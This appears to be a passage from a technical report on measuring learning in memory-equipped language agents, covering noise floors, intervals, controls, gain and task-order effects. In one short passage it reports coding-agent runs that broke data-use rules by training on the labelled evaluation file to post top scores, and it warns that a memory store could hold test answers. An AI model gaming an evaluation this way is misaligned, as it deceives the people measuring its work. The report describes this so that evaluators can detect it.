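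### What each formula gives when memory does nothing

Suppose the memory has no effect, so the agent solves a given instance with the same probability p at every test. The calculations below are this report's own.

Signed backward transfer subtracts one result from another. Both results average p, so their difference averages 0. The same is true of forward transfer. A single difference may be +1 or −1, but these cancel over many instances.

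Forgetting in SeqMem-Eval, the framework of Dong and colleagues, takes the best result on an instance and subtracts the latest one. After k tests the best result is 1 unless the agent failed all of them, which has probability (1 − p)^k. Expected forgetting is therefore:

$$E[F] = 1 - (1-p)^k - p$$

For p = 0.6, an agent that has lost nothing gets an expected forgetting score of 0.24 with two tests and 0.37 with four. With more tests, the score approaches 1 − p, because the agent eventually solves nearly every instance at least once.

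Setting negative differences to zero (rectifying them) has the same effect. A false loss then appears whenever a success comes before a failure, which happens with probability p(1 − p), or 0.24 for p = 0.6. If the experimenter averages five runs at each point before rectifying, the expected false loss falls to about 0.12, but averaging after rectifying leaves it at 0.24 regardless of the number of runs.

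These are the false losses in percentage points:

| Success rate p | Signed difference | Best of two tests minus latest | Best of four tests minus latest | Cut at zero, single runs | Cut at zero, means of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 16 | 39 | 16 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 24 | 37 | 24 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 7 |

The forgetting measure of Chaudhry and colleagues is less affected by random variation because it takes the maximum over average scores instead of single results. If an agent solves each of 100 held-out instances with probability 0.7, its average score has a standard deviation of 4.6 points. The best of four earlier scores will then be about 4.7 points too high on average, which adds the same amount of false forgetting. This could explain part of the 10- and 12-point falls in the OpenCode test in the previous section, since each peak was the best of several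 scores.

Real instances differ in difficulty, which lowers these floors. An instance that the agent always solves, or never solves, can't produce a false loss. For two tests, the expected value over a set of instances is:

$$\overline{p(1-p)} = \bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) - \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

If half the instances have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.3, the average success rate is still 0.6, but false forgetting is 15 points instead of 24. If the agent always solves 60 percent of the instances and never solves the rest, false forgetting is zero.

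The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures the share of all variation in the results that comes from lasting differences between instances. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) applies it to repeated agent trials, with up to 64 per question in one illustration. With pass-or-fail scores, the floor for two tests is the uniform value multiplied by 1 − ICC. An average score of 0.6 and an ICC of 0.75 would give a floor of 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.06, or 6 points.

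Bjarnason and colleagues also measured false forgetting directly, although they were studying something else. They tested agents without memory and reported pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If memory does nothing, the best of k results averages pass@k and the latest result averages pass@1, so the difference between them is exactly the false forgetting in SeqMem-Eval's formula. For Devstral-2 with a minimal agent loop, pass@1 was 63.5 percent and pass@5 was 76.2 percent, a difference of 12.7 points. If every issue had been equally hard, the difference would have been about 36 points. The largest difference among their twelve configurations was 24.9 points, at temperature 0.

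The 12.7 points also show that a stable average guarantees little, because Devstral-2's overall score in that set-up had a standard deviation of only 1.1 points.

### The floors beside published scores

Dong and colleagues used temperatures of 0.7 for Qwen3-8B and 1.0 for MiniMax-M2.7, and their forgetting formula takes the maximum over single results without averaging first. Noise alone would make forgetting grow with the horizon, as it did in their results, because their approximation takes the maximum over one result at the first horizon, two at the second, and so on. If each attempt succeeded with probability p = 0.6 and memory had no effect, expected forgetting at four successive horizons would be 0, 24, 34 and 37 points.

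Without a reported forgetting curve for the memory-free agent, nobody can tell how much of the increase is real. Changing the spacing of the tests could help, because false forgetting depends on the number of tests, while true forgetting should depend on the number of updates between them. If four retests within ten updates give the same curve as four retests spread over hundreds of updates, the updates are probably not the cause.

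The peak-to-end drop has a similar problem. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if the cumulative average is highest at the end of the stream. Even an agent without memory would usually have a positive drop.

In *PATH-Bench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retest one recurring task. They call the average rise in its score backward transfer and the average fall forgetting, counting changes in the other direction as zero in each average. They run each of their 50 task sequences five times, but don't state the temperature or whether they average the five runs before or after setting changes to zero.

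On BigCodeBench, a set of pass-or-fail programming tasks, the memory-free agent averaged about 70 percent. If every task had that success rate, noise would give both measures a floor of 21 points if the cut came before the averaging and 11 points if it came after. The published rises lie between 3.1 and 10.3 points, so noise could in principle account for all of them. The true floor must be lower, since tasks differ in difficulty. It may not be much lower, because Yang and colleagues removed tasks that strong models already solved reliably, which would have added almost no noise.

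Subtracting the average fall from the average rise recovers the signed change, which has no floor. The last column is calculated here:

| Memory system | Earlier tasks mostly | Average rise | Average fall | Signed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSkill | Helpful | 6.9 | 7.0 | −0.1 |
| HippoRAG-v2 | Helpful | 10.3 | 5.3 | +5.0 |
| BGE-M3 RAG | Helpful | 6.2 | 11.5 | −5.3 |
| AutoSkill | Interfering | 7.4 | 7.9 | −0.5 |
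| BGE-M3 RAG | Interfering | 3.1 | 18.1 | −14.9 |

AutoSkill's figures look like noise, because its rises and falls are equal in size, as they would be for an agent with a constant success rate. Real gains on some tasks and real losses on others could produce the same averages. BGE-M3 RAG, which retrieves similar past trajectories, had falls nearly six times its rises when most of the earlier tasks were chosen to interfere. Noise alone is unlikely to produce such a gap, since it doesn't favour either direction.

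Scoring the memory-free agent with the same formulas would show how much apparent transfer and forgetting random variation alone produces. Yang and colleagues leave those scores blank, but they probably already have the results needed to calculate them, because they report the agent's average performance, which includes the recurring task.

Sorting instances by a single result, as Hu and colleagues did to separate hard instances from easy ones, causes a related error. Some of the memory-free agent's 46 failures in ALFWorld were probably bad luck, and it would have solved those instances on a second try. Part of the gain of at least 37 points on hard instances may therefore be luck evening out. (Their comparison between two agents with memory is safer, because neither agent's results decided which instances counted as hard.)

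### The interval around a transfer score

A signed score is right on average, but any single measurement can still be far off. Take two accuracies near 0.7, each from 200 trials. If all the trials are independent, the 95 percent interval around their difference is:

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{200} + \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{200}} \approx \pm 0.09$$

A measured transfer of +5 points is then compatible with a true transfer anywhere from −4 to +14 points. When an accuracy is near 0 or 100 percent, this formula makes the interval too narrow. The Wilson interval, which *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses for success rates, is a better choice for each accuracy.

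Hu and colleagues measured each accuracy over 200 trials, from two runs on 100 instances at a temperature of 0.5. Separate intervals for their 32 transfer scores exclude zero in only three cases: −9.5 and +15.0 for forward transfer, and −10.0 for backward transfer. One or two of the 32 intervals would exclude zero by chance even if nothing had transferred.

Their main conclusion is more reliable than these individual scores. In forward transfer to the harder family, the gap between raw trajectories and bundled insights is 16 points in ALFWorld (interval about ±12) and 16.5 in BabyAI (about ±14). This is reasonable evidence that the two formats transfer differently, but the evidence that bundled insights transfer positively is weaker.

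Several of the scores also share a baseline. With separate insights in BabyAI, the agent scored 75.5 on the easier family after learning only that family. Hu and colleagues subtracted this figure to get both the −10.0 for backward transfer and the −1.0 for forward transfer. If the 75.5 was a few points too high by luck, both scores are too low by the same amount, so they are not independent evidence against the design.

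#### Pairing the instances

The ±9-point figure is calculated as if the two accuracies came from independent trials. But evaluations usually use the same held-out instances for both memory states, and an instance that is hard with one tends to be hard with the other. Comparing results instance by instance removes the effect of this shared difficulty.

Suppose the experimenter tests 200 instances once with each memory state, and both states solve 70 percent. If the results were independent, the two states would disagree on about 84 instances. If they disagree on only 40, the interval shrinks to:

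$$\pm 1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{40}}{200} \approx \pm 0.06$$

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes noise caused by a model's varying answers to the same question from noise caused by the choice of questions. With the 164 problems of HumanEval and models that score near 50 percent, an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem can detect a difference of about 11 points. Either pairing or averaging many answers per problem reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. The combination helps so much because pairing removes most of the question noise, and averaging removes the answer noise, which is usually the larger part once the questions are paired.

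### Counting memory builds

A memory-based agent has another source of variation, which pairing can't remove. It succeeds and fails on different instances in each pass through the task stream, so it writes different notes. A lucky early success may add a good strategy to memory that helps with the next hundred instances. That luck affects every test on the finished memory store, so a claim about a memory design needs results from several stores, each built in a separate pass.

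Take the earlier example again, with 200 trials per accuracy, and suppose that each accuracy comes from two builds tested on 100 instances each. If the builds themselves differ with a standard deviation of 4 points (an invented figure), the interval widens from ±9 to ±12. Further tests help less than further builds:

| Builds per condition | Tests per build | Total tests per condition | 95 percent interval |
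|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 200 | ±12 |
| 2 | 500 | 1,000 | ±9 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | ±5 |

With two builds, running more tests cannot narrow the interval below about ±8. The table also understates the uncertainty in the small experiment because it treats the 4 points as known. An experimenter who estimates the variation from two builds per condition needs a multiplier of 4.30 instead of 1.96, which more than doubles the interval. With five builds per condition, the multiplier is 2.31.

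Little is known about how much memory builds differ. Dong and colleagues ran every method through one fixed order of instances and reported no intervals. They explain that each new order would require rebuilding the memory and repeating all the tests. Even a second build with the same order would show how much the result changes by chance alone.

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) measured how much coding agents' results vary between repeated runs, although their agents had no memory between runs. In each run, an agent had up to 40 experiments to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each and scored the programs by AUC, the chance that a program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Scores from the same pairing typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, more than the 0.0095 gap between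 the best and worst pairing averages. Rerunning a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002, so almost all the variation came from producing the program, and testing one program many times would have revealed almost none of it. A memory store is also the product of a long series of decisions, so much of the variation in its scores may likewise come from building it, though testing a store is far noisier than rerunning a program.

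In comparisons based on three runs per pairing, the weaker agent came out ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that they would need about 39 to 113 runs of each agent to detect the differences they observed. The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at a typical level of variation, about nine runs per agent give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point improvement on 500 issues. The same formula gives about 13 builds per condition for a transfer of 5 points measured on 100 instances with scores near 70 percent, or about 23 if the builds differ by the 4 points assumed above.

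### Controls and fresh runs

The memory-free agent serves as a no-effect control. The experimenter tests it as often as the agent with memory and applies the same formula, including any maximum or cutoff. Any forgetting the formula gives for this agent is false, because the agent stores nothing between tasks.

This control is less accurate when memory changes the success rate. With two tests, the floor is 24 points at p = 0.6 but 16 at p = 0.8, so an agent whose memory raises its success rate from 0.6 to 0.8 has less false forgetting than its memory-free version. A closer control uses a snapshot of the memory from just after the agent learned the family. The experimenter tests the agent k times with this snapshot, without letting it change, and scores the results as if they came from k successive memory states.

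Subtracting the control from the measured forgetting still doesn't give the true loss. Suppose an agent's true success rate on an instance falls from 0.8 to 0.5. With single runs and rectified scores, where negative differences are set to zero, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. Subtracting the snapshot control's 0.16 leaves 0.24, which is less than the true loss of 0.30. The expected signed difference is 0.30. The control can show whether a forgetting score is larger than noise would produce, but the signed difference is a better estimate of the amount of forgetting, so papers that publish rectified scores should publish the signed ones too.

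Fresh runs prevent a lucky score from inflating the measured drop from a peak. The experimenter finds the memory state with the highest score, restores that snapshot, tests it again, and uses only the new result as the peak. The latest state also needs fresh runs if its low score prompted the comparison. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns more generally against selecting the best run after inspecting the results. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka avoid this bias by choosing the best of three programs on one dataset and scoring it on another, where its median advantage over a single attempt was 0.0081.

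A high score that holds up in fresh runs may still come from breaking the rules. In the same experiment, ten of 312 runs broke the rules on using data, for example by training on the labelled evaluation file. These ten runs included the seven highest scores, and their programs would score just as well on a second test. Similarly, an agent's best memory state could score well because it contains a note with test answers, and the experimenter would have to read the memory store to find out.

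## Area under the learning curve and gain over a memory-free agent

Forward transfer, backward transfer and forgetting compare an agent's scores at a few moments, so they show little about how fast it learns. The area under the learning curve measures this by averaging the agent's score over a learning period, so an agent that improves early has a larger area than one that reaches the same score late.

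### Two definitions from continual learning

Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, introduced the measure for neural networks that see each training example only once. They trained the network on small batches and tested it on held-out examples after every batch. If a(k,b) is the accuracy on task k after b batches of that task, the learning curve area (LCA) over the first β batches is:

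$$\mathrm{LCA}_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta+1}\sum_{b=0}^{\beta} Z_b, \qquad Z_b = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} a(k,b)$$

Suppose two networks both score 0.20 before the first batch and 0.69 after the third. After the first and second batches, one scores 0.50 and 0.65, and the other scores 0.30 and 0.45. The first has an area of 0.51 and the second 0.41, despite their equal final scores. Chaudhry and colleagues keep β small to measure how well a network learns from a few examples, since over a long period most of the average would come from the final plateau. With β = 0, the area is just the score before the first batch. They equate this with the 2017 version of forward transfer, although the 2017 formula also subtracts the score of an untrained network.

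Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*, turned the area into a measure of forward transfer. In their benchmark, a simulated robot arm learns 20 manipulation tasks in a row, with a million steps of practice on each. They compare its learning curve on each task with that of a network that learns only that task:

$$\mathrm{FT}_i = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_i - \mathrm{AUC}_i^{\mathrm{ref}}}{1 - \mathrm{AUC}_i^{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

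AUC is the average success rate during the million steps. If the reference network, a within-task baseline, averages 0.50 and the continual learner averages 0.55, forward transfer is the gain of 0.05 divided by the largest possible gain of 0.50, or 0.10. The earlier tasks produced a tenth of the possible improvement over the reference.

Forward transfer is divided by 1 minus the reference area, so small differences produce large scores when the reference is already good. With a reference area of 0.98 and a learner's area of 0.96, forward transfer is −1, and with a reference area of 1 it is undefined. Wołczyk and colleagues avoided such easy tasks, but a language agent may start near the maximum score on many task families. *The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead prints the denominator as 1 minus the learner's own area, perhaps by mistake. A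 learner with an area of 0.80 against a reference of 0.50 has a forward transfer of 0.60 by the first formula and 1.50 by the second.

### Reading the curve of a language agent

Because a language agent starts out competent, it can have a large area without learning. If it solves 80 percent of the instances with no memory and learns nothing, its area is 0.80. An agent that starts weaker, and whose success rate rises steadily from 0.20 to 0.80, has an area of 0.50.

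Learning curves also differ in what their points measure. Chaudhry and colleagues tested on the same held-out examples after every batch, but each point on an agent's online curve comes from a different instance. A run of hard instances therefore looks like forgetting, and probably caused the dip that most memory methods shared on APIBench.

Subtracting the memory-free agent's score on the same instances deals with both problems. If s(t) is the score with memory on instance t and s₀(t) the memory-free score, the average gain is:

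$$\bar{G} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[s(t) - s_0(t)\right]$$

The gain over a memory-free agent is the area between that agent's learning curve and the curve of the agent with memory. A strong agent that learns nothing has a gain of zero, and a hard instance lowers both agents' scores.

It is still an average, though, and very different curves can share one:

| Score during the stream | Area | Final score | Slope over the whole stream | Share of the stream needed to reach 0.60 |
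|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat at 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | Never reaches it |
| Rises in a straight line from 0 to 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.90 | +0.90 | Two thirds |
| Falls in a straight line from 0.90 to 0 | 0.45 | 0 | −0.90 | None, but soon drops below it |

The rising agent's final score is twice the flat agent's. If a memory-free agent scored 0.40 throughout, both agents would have an average gain of 0.05, but the final gain would be 0.50 for the rising agent and 0.05 for the flat one. Measuring what an agent can do now requires the final score, preferably from a held-out test of the last snapshot. The slope shows whether the agent was still improving when the experiment stopped.

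The amount of experience an agent needs to reach a set score is the most direct measure of learning speed, but it is noisy, because a lucky streak can make the agent reach the score early. The experimenter should fix the target score in advance and compare it with the agent's average score over, say, 20 instances. The measure is useless if the memory-free agent already exceeds the target.

### Gain in Continual Learning Bench

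*Continual Learning Bench*, published in June 2026, uses gain as one of its two main measures. The hidden structure takes a different form in each of its six domains:

| Domain | Instances | What the agent can discover | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which channels have transmitters, including silent ones | Overlap between the reported and true channels |
| Software engineering | 19 | The layout and test commands of two Python projects | Fixing a bug in few steps |
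| Disease forecasting | 20 | Survival factors shared by five studies that code their data differently | Beating a study-wide average |
| Database querying | 40 | Disguised column names and inconsistent units | A correct answer after few queries |
| Poker | 120 | The fixed habits of three opponents | Profit per hand |
| Sales forecasting | 12 | Growth and price patterns across three shops | Accurate five-year forecasts |

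Each domain in the benchmark must also leave agents plenty of room to improve, and its earlier instances must contain information that helps with later ones. Two or three domain experts reviewed each task. Some domains change midway. For example, a database migration after question 20 makes some of the agent's knowledge out of date.

Each system runs once through the sequence with its accumulated state ("stateful") and once on every instance separately ("stateless"). Gain on an instance is the stateful reward minus the stateless reward. To combine domains with different scales, the benchmark divides the average gain by the room above the stateless score:

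$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}^{\,\mathrm{sf}} - \bar{r}^{\,\mathrm{sl}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}^{\,\mathrm{sl}}}$$

Normalised gain has the same form as forward transfer in *Continual World*, but its baseline agent never learns. On the database questions, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.551 with its state and 0.205 without it, out of a maximum of 1. Its normalised gain is therefore 0.346 / 0.795, or 43.6 percent.

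A second measure, normalised reward, compares every system with stateless GPT-5.4. It shows how well a system performs after learning, regardless of its initial performance.

The simplest system keeps the whole history of past interactions in the prompt until it no longer fits. The others are a notepad that the model rewrites itself; Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant; ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons; and the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which condense long conversations automatically. These are the results for the three models that ran with more than one system, in percent with 95 percent intervals:

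| Model | System | Normalised gain | Normalised reward | Cost of all six domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 22.3 | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 19.0 | $39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 3.5 | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 20.1 | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 15.1 | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex (one run) | 14.6 | 6.6 | $27 |
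| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 4.6 | $63 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 8.0 | $14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history | 6.2 ± 3.8 | −5.6 | $15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 9.4 ± 3.0 | −0.2 | $13 |

The paper concludes that keeping past interactions in context outperforms systems dedicated to managing memory. The full history clearly outperforms ACE and, with two of the three models, the notepad. But Mem0 matches the full history on gain with GPT-5.4, and the notepad does slightly better than the full history with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The sequences are also short enough for a full history to be practical.

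The averages combine very different results. These normalised gains, in percent, are calculated here from the raw totals for each domain:

| Domain | Sonnet 4.6, full history | GPT-5.4, full history | GPT-5.4, Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 24 | 38 | 20 |
| Software engineering | 23 | 7 | 27 |
| Disease forecasting | 7 | −2 | −3 |
| Database querying | 25 | 24 | 36 |
| Poker | 3 | −4 | −2 |
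| Sales forecasting | 71 | 57 | 42 |

With GPT-5.4, the full history works better than Mem0 for radio monitoring and sales, but worse for software and databases. One possible reason is that a search can find a column name as a separate fact, whereas mapping the radio band requires combining all the earlier scans. Sales forecasting accounts for nearly half of Sonnet's average gain of 25.4. Each year the agent receives sales records from only one shop and loses access to older records, so part of this gain comes from having kept the data.

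In disease forecasting and poker, most systems learned little or did worse with experience. In poker, Sonnet with a notepad won 115 big blinds (the unit of betting) over the 120 hands, compared with 317 when it treated each hand separately. Some agents also overreacted to recent feedback. One agent revised its estimate of bed frame sales in New York downward and forecast flat demand for the next five years. A year later it revised the estimate upward and forecast growth of about 16 percent a year.

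Gain can also make a bad system look good. In disease forecasting, Sonnet with a notepad has the highest gain of all twelve configurations, +0.80, and the lowest reward, −0.78. Its stateless reward was −1.58, so it had a lot of room to improve.

A further weakness is that each stateless baseline ran only once, while most systems ran five times with their state. The intervals for gain in the individual domains are identical to those for reward, so they omit the baseline's uncertainty. This matters a great deal in poker, where stateless GPT-5.4 won 134 big blinds in the full-history set-up, 90 with Mem0, 142 with ACE and 81 with the notepad, all on the same hands. The set-ups differ in more than memory, so chance may not explain the whole spread of 61. But the four systems' measured gains lie between −38 and +2, and a second run of the baselines could easily reorder them.

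The benchmark also divides gain into two parts. Stability is the gain on the first instance after a change, such as a new opponent, when the agent can rely only on older experience. Plasticity is the gain on all other instances. Full-history GPT-5.4 has almost no stability, and the paper suggests that the model loses information when conditions change. But the formula weights each part by its number of instances, and only 5 of the 120 poker hands are the first against a new or returning opponent, so stability would be a small part of the total even if the agent forgot nothing.

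### Learning or extra computation

Gain includes both the benefit of experience and the benefit of the extra tokens a stateful agent usually spends on reading and writing its memory. Spending more doesn't guarantee a higher gain. With GPT-5.4, ACE cost over three times as much as using the full history and gained less than half as much. But this comparison doesn't show what a memory-free agent could do with a larger budget.

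In some domains, a memory-free agent clearly gains nothing by thinking longer. In the radio monitoring domain of *Continual Learning Bench*, all twelve configurations scored about 19.76 out of 90 without memory. A silent transmitter leaves no trace in the current scan, so more thinking can't find it. GPT-5.4 with its full history scored 46.2, and the difference has to come from earlier scans. In poker or software engineering, a memory-free agent might well do better if it thought longer before each move.

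An equal-token control would measure this. The experimenter counts the tokens the agent with memory uses per instance, including those used to update the memory, and allows the memory-free agent the same number. That agent can use them to reason for longer, or to make several attempts and choose the most common answer. It must not learn which attempt was right unless the agent with memory also gets that information before answering.

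Suppose a memory-free agent solves 40 percent of the instances with 10,000 tokens per instance and 46 percent with 30,000. An agent with memory solves 58 percent with 30,000. The ordinary gain, from 40 to 58 percent, is 18 points, and the extra budget alone can produce 6 of them. The other 12 come from using the extra tokens for memory instead of more reasoning.

Reading a token and generating one are different kinds of work, so the experimenter should match the two counts separately where possible. A second control could fill the prompt with irrelevant notes of the same length to test whether the content of the notes matters. This was in doubt in the energy research tasks where shuffled memory cards helped as much as matching ones. Memory can also reduce token use by letting the agent skip a search it has done before, so the fullest comparison would plot score against budget for both agents.

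#### Evidence from StreamBench

*StreamBench* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2024) came close to such a control two years earlier. It turned seven datasets into streams, told the agent after each answer whether it was right, and reported the agent's average accuracy over the whole stream. This average is the area under the online learning curve. It understates what an improving agent can do by the end because it includes the early failures. In the rising-line example, cumulative accuracy ends at 0.45 while the agent is solving 90 percent of new instances.

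They also tested methods that spend extra tokens without remembering anything. In Self-Refine, for instance, the model criticises and revises its own answer. The scores below are averages over GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, for writing database queries (Spider), calling software tools (ToolBench), medical diagnosis (DDXPlus) and questions that require several documents (HotpotQA):

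| Method | Spider | ToolBench | DDXPlus | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 67.9 | 61.4 | 52.9 | 48.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 61.5 | 59.0 | 58.2 | 52.5 |
| Self-Refine | 67.8 | 60.7 | 52.9 | 43.5 |
| A few fixed, correct examples | 68.6 | 68.6 | 61.0 | 53.1 |
| Memory of the agent's own correct answers | 74.6 | 71.3 | 70.6 | 54.8 |

All the methods answered the same instances, so subtracting the first row gives the average gain. Extra computation doesn't explain the gain on Spider or ToolBench, where both reasoning methods did slightly worse than a direct answer. The fixed examples, without any experience of the stream, produce nearly three quarters of the gain on ToolBench and HotpotQA and a little under half on DDXPlus. Much of the benefit of memory on those tasks may have come from showing the agent what a good answer looks like.

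Wu and colleagues didn't match the number of tokens, and the models predate LLMs trained to reason at length. A newer model would probably benefit more from a larger token budget, so the control is more necessary now than these results suggest.

#### Evidence from Evo-Memory

*Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) also builds streams from existing datasets, including ALFWorld, BabyAI and two other interactive environments. It labels its plots of cumulative success in these environments "not learning curves" and compares each with a baseline on the same sequence, for the reasons given above.

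The best method, ReMem, lets the agent reason and discard unhelpful memories any number of times before each action, which makes it hard to tell how much the memory contributes. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, average success in the four environments was 24 percent for the plain baseline and 78 percent for ReMem. ReAct, which reasons between actions but stores nothing for later tasks, reached 57 percent, so 33 of the 54 points ReMem gained over the baseline were available without stored experience. ExpRAG, which retrieves similar past tasks, reached 63 percent, only 6 points above ReAct. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ReAct gained just 5 points over the baseline and ReMem gained 23, so the share of the gain available without stored experience also depends on the model.

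Wei and colleagues state that all methods had fixed API budgets, but they measure efficiency in steps. ReMem cut the average number of steps on ALFWorld from 22.6 to 11.5. A step ends only when the agent acts, no matter how much it thinks first, so halving the steps may not have halved the computation.

### Switching memory on and off

Agents in *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) can't use the full-history method that did best in *Continual Learning Bench*. Each of the 204 episodes starts in a new session with an empty prompt, so an agent can carry forward only what it has stored. The episodes belong to 26 task families, which test whether a personal assistant can remember a fact, reuse a procedure, look up stored information at the right moment, or replace outdated information.

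Each test episode runs twice, once with access to what the agent stored in earlier episodes and once without. The prompt, tools, grader and random seed are the same. For task family f, the result is a gain on identical instances:

$$\Delta_f = S_f^{\mathrm{on}} - S_f^{\mathrm{off}}$$

Comparing later episodes with the agent's first episode in the family would be easier, but the first may be harder or easier than the rest. Extra control episodes check for other explanations for a gap, for example by removing the earlier information or planting outdated notes and wrong skills. Xue and colleagues accept a gap as evidence of learning only if it is larger than these explanations could produce.

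With memory, the Hermes agent framework scored between 0.13 and 0.24 higher than without it across seven models, on a scale from 0 to 1. With GPT-5.4, the score rose from 0.51 to 0.75. The matched runs don't control for the number of tokens used. Extra thinking couldn't recover missing information such as a user's stated preference, but agents scored about 0.5 without memory, so they could earn part of the credit by other means.

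Xue and colleagues also examine logs and saved files to see whether the agent stored, retrieved and updated the right information. The frameworks Hermes and nanobot both gained 0.13 with MiniMax-M2.7. Nanobot's gain came mostly from replacing outdated information (+0.37), and it did worse on procedures (−0.06). It also left weaker evidence of the expected steps, scoring 0.57 against Hermes's 0.64. This evidence can't prove that a stored item caused the success, so Xue and colleagues suggest testing that by deleting or corrupting the item and rerunning the test.

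They then added five mechanisms to Hermes, which raised its average gain from 0.13 to 0.15. Over three runs the variation was ±0.04 for the original and ±0.06 for the new version, so they don't claim a stable improvement. The largest gain in this experiment, 0.17, came from adding only one of the five, a rule that makes the agent consult its memory before answering a question that depends on the past. Choosing a design by gain alone would have meant choosing this version, although it scored 0.55 with memory on, compared with 0.66 for the original Hermes. Its gain was higher because the score with memory off fell even further, from 0.53 to 0.38.

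## How the order of experience changes the scores

In a pilot for PATH-Bench, Yang and colleagues ran four agents through 50 tasks from LifelongAgentBench in two different orders, with three random seeds for each order. Clin, an agent that stores rules about cause and effect, had the highest average score in one order and the lowest in the other. Agent Workflow Memory moved from second place to first. In the ranking by forward transfer, Clin fell from first to third and BGE-M3 RAG rose from fourth to second.

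An agent's performance is path-dependent if it varies with the order of the agent's earlier experience, not only with the content. This can't happen without memory, because nothing carries over between tasks. An agent with memory uses its store on each task and then adds to it, so an early difference can affect everything that follows.

The classical metrics also depend on order in a simpler way. Suppose experience on family A raises the score on family B by 10 points, while experience on B does nothing for A. Forward transfer is +10 if the agent learns A first and 0 if it learns B first, because the formula leaves out the first family. A transfer score therefore depends on the particular stream as well as the agent.

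### Separating order from chance

The pilot doesn't show how much of the change in ranking came from the order. With three runs per order, agents with similar scores can swap places by chance, and Yang and colleagues report the ranks but not the scores. The natural control is to repeat the same order and measure how much the ranking changes.

Bell and Lawrence (2022), in *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning*, used this control on small neural networks that classified striped patterns. They trained each network on six tasks, then trained it again in the same order with a new random seed, and again in a new order. The new seed changed average forgetting by about 0.005, and the new order changed it significantly more. In sets of three tasks, swapping the last two changed average forgetting by 0.11. Task order still affects newer methods, according to *Mitigating Task-Order Sensitivity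 and Forgetting via Hierarchical Second-Order Consolidation* (2026).

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, ran a similar test on language agents. They used two memory methods with GPT-5-mini: Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, which writes general lessons from successes and failures and retrieves the relevant ones. The agents worked through WebArena and VisualWebArena, a version that requires them to interpret images, in the default order and in two shuffled orders, with three complete passes per order. These are the average success rates, in percent:

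| Benchmark and method | Memory-free | Default order | First shuffle | Second shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.8 | 54.1 | 49.1 | 49.8 |
| WebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.8 | 56.3 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| VisualWebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.9 | 54.5 | 52.4 | 52.9 |
| VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.9 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 56.4 |

On WebArena, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points in the default order, which could easily be chance (p = 0.23), but lost about 6 points in both shuffles. Ye and colleagues found smaller losses with two other models. Shuffling lowered ReasoningBank's score from 40.5 to 37.0 percent with GPT-OSS-120B and from 51.0 to 48.0 percent with Gemini-2.5-Pro. In both cases, this put it below the memory-free score. On VisualWebArena, shuffling made no clear difference to ReasoningBank.

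Ye and colleagues point out that the default order tends to run from easy tasks to hard ones, which may have helped the agents. But in Wei and colleagues' tests on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, ExpRAG averaged 57 percent with easy tasks first and 69 percent with hard tasks first. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) reports how accurately a system with memory predicts the next step of an agent's run. On ALFWorld, accuracy was 42.4 percent in a shuffled order and 38.0 percent when similar tasks were grouped together. Without memory, accuracy varied between orders by less than 1 point on five of six benchmarks, so the tasks themselves were not the cause.

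Order can change scores substantially when the stream is short. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested three memory methods on the same five episodes of simulated trading in three orders, and a different method ranked first in each order. In the original order, SkillOpt, which edits a single skill document, finished 5.6 points above an agent that stored nothing, but in the reverse order it finished 3.9 points below. SkillBoost, which compares several candidate documents before saving one, finished 0.2 points below the same agent in the original order and 5.9 points above it in the reverse order.

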